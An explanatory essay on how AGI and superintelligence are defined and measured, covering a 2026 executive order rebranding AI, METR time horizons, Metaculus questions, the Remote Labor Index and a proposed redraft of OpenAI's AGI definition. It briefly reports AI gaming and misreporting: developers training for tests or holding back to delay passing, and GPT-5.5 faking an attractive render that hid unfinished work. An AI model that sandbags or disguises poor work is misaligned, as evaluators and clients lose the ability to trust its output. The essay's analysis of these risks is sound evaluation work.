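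On the same day, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats as separate from the order. The accord is voluntary, though Trump praised it as "morally binding", according to a Deadline report quoted by Political Wire. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Despite the accord's title, this deadline applies whether or not a company is close to superintelligence, and checking whether a company has hired an auditor doesn't require a definition of the term.

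Federal agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) cites a State Department page that describes a project as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicts that Congress will use SI only for a model at or close to "the high bar of super intelligence", so Congress and the executive branch may soon mean different things by the term.

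In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects organisations to struggle with two vocabularies that sometimes refer to the same systems. A company filling in a federal form might truthfully answer that it has no superintelligence, in the usual sense, when the agency wants to know whether it uses any AI. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) raises a similar concern about state laws and industry standards, which still refer to AI.

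The government's new definition could also lead people to misread older documents. About a week before the order, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, described a RAND paper on how the United States should act "on an uncertain path to superintelligence". A reader applying the new definition would think the country had reached superintelligence decades ago. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated March, quotes a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which under the new definition would include spam filters. Few people would make either mistake with the whole document in front of them, but a headline, a search result or a count of how often agencies mention superintelligence provides much less context.

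Opinion polls may be distorted more, because respondents see only a sentence or two. Suppose that 60% of people would support a ban on superintelligence if they pictured a machine far beyond human ability, and 20% would if they pictured today's chatbots. If everyone pictures the first, support is 60%. If 30% of respondents adopt the new sense and picture chatbots, support falls to 48% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%), less than a majority, although nobody has changed their mind about either kind of system. The government's spelling, with two words and capital letters, doesn't help in a telephone poll because respondents can't hear it.

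Surveys about when superintelligence will arrive have the same weakness, since some people may now answer that it is already here. Nobody has measured how many respondents understand the word in the new way, and the number may be small. Pollsters can avoid the problem by describing the system they mean without naming it.

### The power to change a threshold

Federal law already has more than one definition of AI. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines AI to include systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from experience. That wording comes from the defence authorisation act for 2019 and differs from the definition in title 15 of the US Code. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress enacted a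 definition that covered all AI, lawmakers who wanted to restrict superintelligence in the older sense would have to use another word or redefine it in every bill.

The European Commission can amend its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to reflect better algorithms or hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In California, only the legislature can change the definition of a frontier model, although the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to do so. The Californian threshold is therefore more likely to become outdated, while the European one is more exposed to quiet lobbying, especially from a company about to cross it. Such lobbying would be easier to spot if the Commission had to publish which existing models each change would bring under the rules or exempt.

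Flexible definitions are harder to justify when the penalty is prison, because people need to know in advance what counts as a crime. A regulator could reasonably revise the tests that decide which models need a yearly audit. But if it could also redefine superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar bill, a project that was legal when it started could become a serious offence before it was finished.

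Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the reporting threshold, which made it easy to update, but Trump abolished the whole system with a signature. He could rename AI just as quickly, but not change the word's meaning in a statute, so no developer's legal duties changed on 29 September.

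## Which measures keep their meaning over time

As the legal thresholds for training computation show, a measure can keep the same wording while its meaning changes. A measure of general AI that people could rely on for a decade would have to meet six conditions:

- The human baseline stays the same, including the year and the tools people had.
- Different judges who examine the same system reach the same verdict.
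- Developers can't pass by training for the test, or put off passing by holding back.
- The best systems are still well short of the top of the scale.
- The result arrives early enough for somebody to act on it.
- A pass reveals something about what people cared about in the first place, such as jobs, safety or scientific progress.

Any measure will eventually need changes. Aguilera Briones proposes that whoever revises a definition should set the new threshold before seeing the results, record the change, make sure people can still interpret the old results, and apply the new version only to later results.

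The last of the six conditions conflicts with most of the others. People care about general AI largely because it could do work that nobody had prepared it for. But a measure is stable only if somebody fixes it in advance, and developers can then prepare for whatever is in it. A score of 600 on a 2016 school maths exam will mean the same thing in 2050, though probably nobody will be interested in it by then. People will still want to know whether AI can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but two people could apply that definition to the same machine and disagree.

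How to balance these conditions depends on the purpose. Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms are reasonable in a rule meant to trigger protective action early, but not in a definition used to decide who has won a dispute.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first "general" one. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the weak version, which consists of four tasks "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". A single system has to be able to do all of them:

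- Convince judges in a Turing test that the human is the machine, at the standard of the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge of the world. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
- Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
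- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only what is on the screen, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The "general" question is harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it. It must assemble a complicated model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions. It must also average 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

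These conditions are much more precise than OpenAI's charter, but some are outdated. The last Loebner contest was in 2019, and the SAT has changed format. Outsiders can't check whether the training data of a model trained on much of the internet includes ten or more SAT exams. The programming problems and exam questions are from 2020 and 2021 and no longer separate the leading models, so the date of "general" AI now depends mostly on the Turing test and the model car. The February 2026 median forecast of 2033 may therefore be largely a forecast about robots, and it could easily mislead someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do any desk job.

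*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four weak conditions because it is the only adversarial one. That also makes it likely to stay useful the longest, since judges can change their questions as machines improve. But the result depends on the judges' skill.

A developer could game the other three weak conditions by training one model on exactly those tasks. The model would count as a single system even if it could do little else. Nobody has much reason to do this to settle a forecasting question, but a company might if a large contract depended on it.

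Metaculus can resolve the "general" question through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's statement that "we're there" would not qualify, because he did not say that Astra met these criteria. A more specific statement could, which gives developers some influence over the result. But Metaculus has kept the two questions separate, so anyone comparing old and new forecasts can see which target each forecast refers to.

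### A score for ten mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
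| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. If the three memory abilities counted double, GPT-5 would score 50%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double instead, it would score 66%. But a system with full marks in everything scores 100% under any weighting, so the weights affect how close AGI seems but not when it arrives.

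The total can also hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores. If AGI requires 100%, however, a minor weakness can disqualify a system. Rhythm is worth one point, so a system that failed only at rhythm would score at most 99%.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their score on descriptions of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. This should keep the measure useful after any one test becomes too easy, and it makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But two evaluators can give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

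Memory is likely to cause the most disagreement. Developers can partly make up for poor long-term memory by letting a model read a huge amount of text at once or search saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't regard them as a substitute for real memory. An employer may not care about the difference if its AI system reliably looks up last month's decisions in its notes.

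The paper scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, it called a score of 100% within a year unlikely. The ten scores could give good warning of AGI, but only if somebody keeps grading new models.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Then it runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

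P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so it can include tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

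The human baseline is fairly stable because METR can keep using the times it has recorded. A task that took someone four hours still counts as a four-hour task even if people using AI can now finish it in one. But the people METR timed were new to their tasks, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace half a day of an experienced employee's work.

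The main problem has been running out of difficult tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR moved to a larger set, but that soon became too easy too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

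METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28%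 to 47%.

If a factor of 2.3 also applied to the November result of 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of growth, that is only about 1.2 doublings in either direction, or a little over four months. The error would matter a lot when deciding whether a model can do a particular job, but much less when forecasting the year AI will reach a given horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for its harder tasks. If it had, that could change the doubling time too.

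The link to general ability is weaker. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clearer instructions and scoring than most jobs have. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the November update, models also had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so this gap may not last.

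*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the METR trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from a general capability index, so the comparison counts against the extrapolation more than against METR's measurements. It is still a good reason not to read "a month-long horizon" as "able to do a month of somebody's job".

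### Paid remote work

A test made of real jobs avoids some of that translation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects for which at least two of the three say the client would.

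The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's score represents about 38 of 240 projects, so its margin of error is nearly five percentage points in each direction. Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable since then, so the best rate is probably higher now.

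Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, professional software, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for improvement. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. These changes suit a test of what AI can do at its best, but they make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

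The human baseline is the best feature of the index. The benchmark stores the professionals' finished work and its price, so nobody in 2030 will have to find people willing to work without AI. Keeping 230 of the projects private makes it difficult to train for the test. These precautions matter because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note.

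The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The judges probably weren't guessing, since many failures were obvious (36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files). But their high agreement doesn't show that they would agree about work close to the professional standard. When they judged which of two AI systems had done better, or whether it was a tie, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI produces more complex work.

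An AI judge would be cheaper than human judges but not accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety calibrated one on older models, and its pass rate for them was about the same as the human judges'. It then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude and unfinished.

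The index also shows that time horizons don't work as a measure for every job. AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. It needed only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained to show that AI can fully automate a profession.

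The choice of scoring unit also matters. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Models can therefore earn about two-thirds of the marks without any of them being good enough to hire.

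### Economic growth

Growth in world economic output is the obvious measure for people who care about transformative AI. It doesn't require a human baseline, it has no upper limit, and no single company can easily manipulate it.

The exact wording still matters. The survey that followed the 2022 forecasting tournament measured its 15% rise in world output from the previous annual peak, so a recovery from a recession would not count as a boom. If output fell from 100 to 90 and then rose 17% to about 105, it would be only 5% above the peak.

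Growth can have causes other than AI, especially in small countries. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of oil. A similar boom is unlikely across the whole world, so a global threshold is safer, although it would miss a transformation limited to a few countries.

Statistics can also understate what AI does. If a legal service that used to cost $500 becomes free, people may be much better off while their spending on it drops to zero. Statisticians try to account for changes in price and quality, but this is difficult for free services.

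National statistics offices handle changes in definition well by revising their older figures to match. When the United States began counting research and development as investment in 2013, it revised its figures back to 1929 so that the change wouldn't create a false jump in growth. AI researchers could similarly retest older models whenever they change a benchmark, as long as those models are still available.

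Davidson's objection that economic signs may come too late applies here. Publication adds further delay, because a year's figures come out only after the year ends, and statisticians may revise them for years afterwards.

### The measures compared

The table also includes training computation, the reported $100 billion profit test, and votes by an expert panel. The ratings are judgements, and some would change with a different version of the measure.

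| Measure | Fixed baseline | Judges agree | Hard to game | Room left | Early warning | Link to what people cared about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Mostly | Except on the Turing test | No | Little | Some | Weak |
| Metaculus, "general" | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mainly in the Turing test and robotics | Some | Fair |
| Ten-ability score | No stated year | Partly | Partly | 43 points above GPT-5 | Good, if somebody keeps scoring | Strong for human-like ability, weak for jobs |
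| METR's time horizon | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Only with new tasks | Good | Strong for software, weak elsewhere |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Yes so far, but less certain near the pass mark | Mostly | Plenty | Good | Strong for self-contained remote work |
| World economic growth | Not needed | Yes, after revisions | Yes | Unlimited | None | Strong for economic transformation |
| Training computation | Not needed | Yes | Partly | Unlimited | Very good | Weak |
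| Profit test | Not needed | Only about past profits | No | Depends on the amount | Little | Weak |
| Expert panel | If the question fixes one | Depends on the members | Partly | Unlimited | Little | Strong |

No measure does well on every criterion. Computation and expert panels have almost opposite strengths. The Remote Labor Index is the most balanced, mainly because it stores real human work and compares new systems with it.

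### Redrafting OpenAI's definition

Aguilera Briones rates the charter's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as "partial" on all five criteria: testability, generality, clarity about autonomy, a specified comparison group, and stability over time. One problem is that nothing specifies how to interpret the list of occupations as work changes.

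The following redraft keeps the charter's emphasis on paid work but is written as a trigger. It uses the stored human work from the Remote Labor Index.

| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Work that American professionals completed in 2025, with a record of its cost |
| Task list | 2,000 assignments chosen at random from all occupations, including physical ones, in proportion to the total wages each occupation paid in 2025 |
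| Autonomy | The system gets the original instructions and materials. A person may answer questions as the client would, but may not do or correct the work |
| Share | The system must succeed on more than 50% of the assignments. The measured percentage is final |
| Cost | Each success must cost less than the professional's work did, after inflation, counting failed attempts and supervision |
| Judge | Three professionals in the occupation, chosen by lot by a body with no stake in the result. They don't know which work is the machine's, and two must find it at least as good |
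| Systems covered | Every system the developer has, released or not |
| Review date | Tests every March and September, and a review of the whole trigger by 31 December 2029. The old rules apply until new ones take effect |
| Replacing a test | If assignments leak, or a system succeeds on over 90% of them, the judging body draws a new set from a sealed archive of 2025 work. It publishes results for both sets, and the new set applies only to later tests |
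| Early notice | The developer must tell the public when a system reaches 10% |

Some of these choices are arbitrary, but they settle arguments in advance. With 2,000 assignments, the margin of error near 50% is about two percentage points, so a result of 50.4% could easily have been 49% with a different sample. Without a rule that the measured percentage is final, the parties would probably argue about such a close result, as people did when Anthropic's estimated acceleration was 1.97 and the threshold was 2.

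The replacement rule prevents anyone from making the test harder by choosing more difficult work. The old and new assignments are random samples from the same archive, so a system should do about equally well on each set. If it did much better on the old set, its developer had probably trained on the leaked assignments.

Testing twice a year is reasonable because time horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

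The early notice needs to come well before 50%. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system's odds of success rose about sevenfold in eight months, from 1:39 to roughly 1:5. If the odds grew at that rate on the new test, the success rate would rise from 25% to 50% in four or five months, and from 10% to 50% in nearly nine. This is a rough estimate from two results, and the test conditions changed between them.

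The desk-based part of the test would be affordable. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and their judges took an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation. At those rates, 2,000 samples would cost $82,000, and using three judges per assignment would take about 1,140 hours for each system. Physical work would cost far more because it can't be stored as files. To test a machine on a plumber's repair, for example, testers would have to build the same broken sink again.

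### Three hard cases

A system succeeds on 95% of desk tasks and no physical ones. If desk work earned 45% of all wages in 2025, the system scores about 43% and does not meet the definition. This is a fair application of the charter, which doesn't exclude physical work. But millions of office workers could lose their jobs without the trigger taking effect. If the task list covered only desk work, the same system would score 95%.

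A company could train a separate program for each of 400 occupations and add another program to choose between them. If together they succeeded on 55% of the assignments, the trigger would take effect, even though none of them could learn a new job. This is arguably the right result under the charter's wording, which refers to "systems" in the plural, but anyone who thinks the "general" in AGI means being able to handle unfamiliar problems would disagree with it. Adding assignments from occupations that didn't exist in 2025 would help test that ability, but the baseline would no longer be fixed.

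Suppose that in 2032 a system succeeds on 60% of the 2025 assignments, and the policy trigger takes effect because the system has outperformed the 2025 workers in the baseline. By then, accountants and designers who use AI do much better work than they did in 2025, and better than the system can do alone. Few people have lost their jobs. The trigger would not take effect if the baseline were 2032 workers. A company that wants to know its obligations in advance would probably prefer the fixed baseline, but a government deciding whether to help unemployed workers should look at the labour market.

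The redraft also leaves out work that doesn't divide into assignments. A manager may spend a year earning a team's trust, and a teacher's success may become clear only after several years, so judges can't compare such work in an afternoon. Unpaid care is excluded because the sample depends on wages. The test also doesn't measure danger, since a system could help someone make a biological weapon while failing at most ordinary jobs. The test would therefore suit a contract or a promise about economic benefits better than a safety rule.

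Defining AGI by this test would, however, make it easier to apply the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. Forecasters could estimate whether a rival had a better-than-even chance of passing the test within two years, and anyone could later check whether it had passed. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, but it could no longer choose a definition of AGI after seeing who was about to build it.
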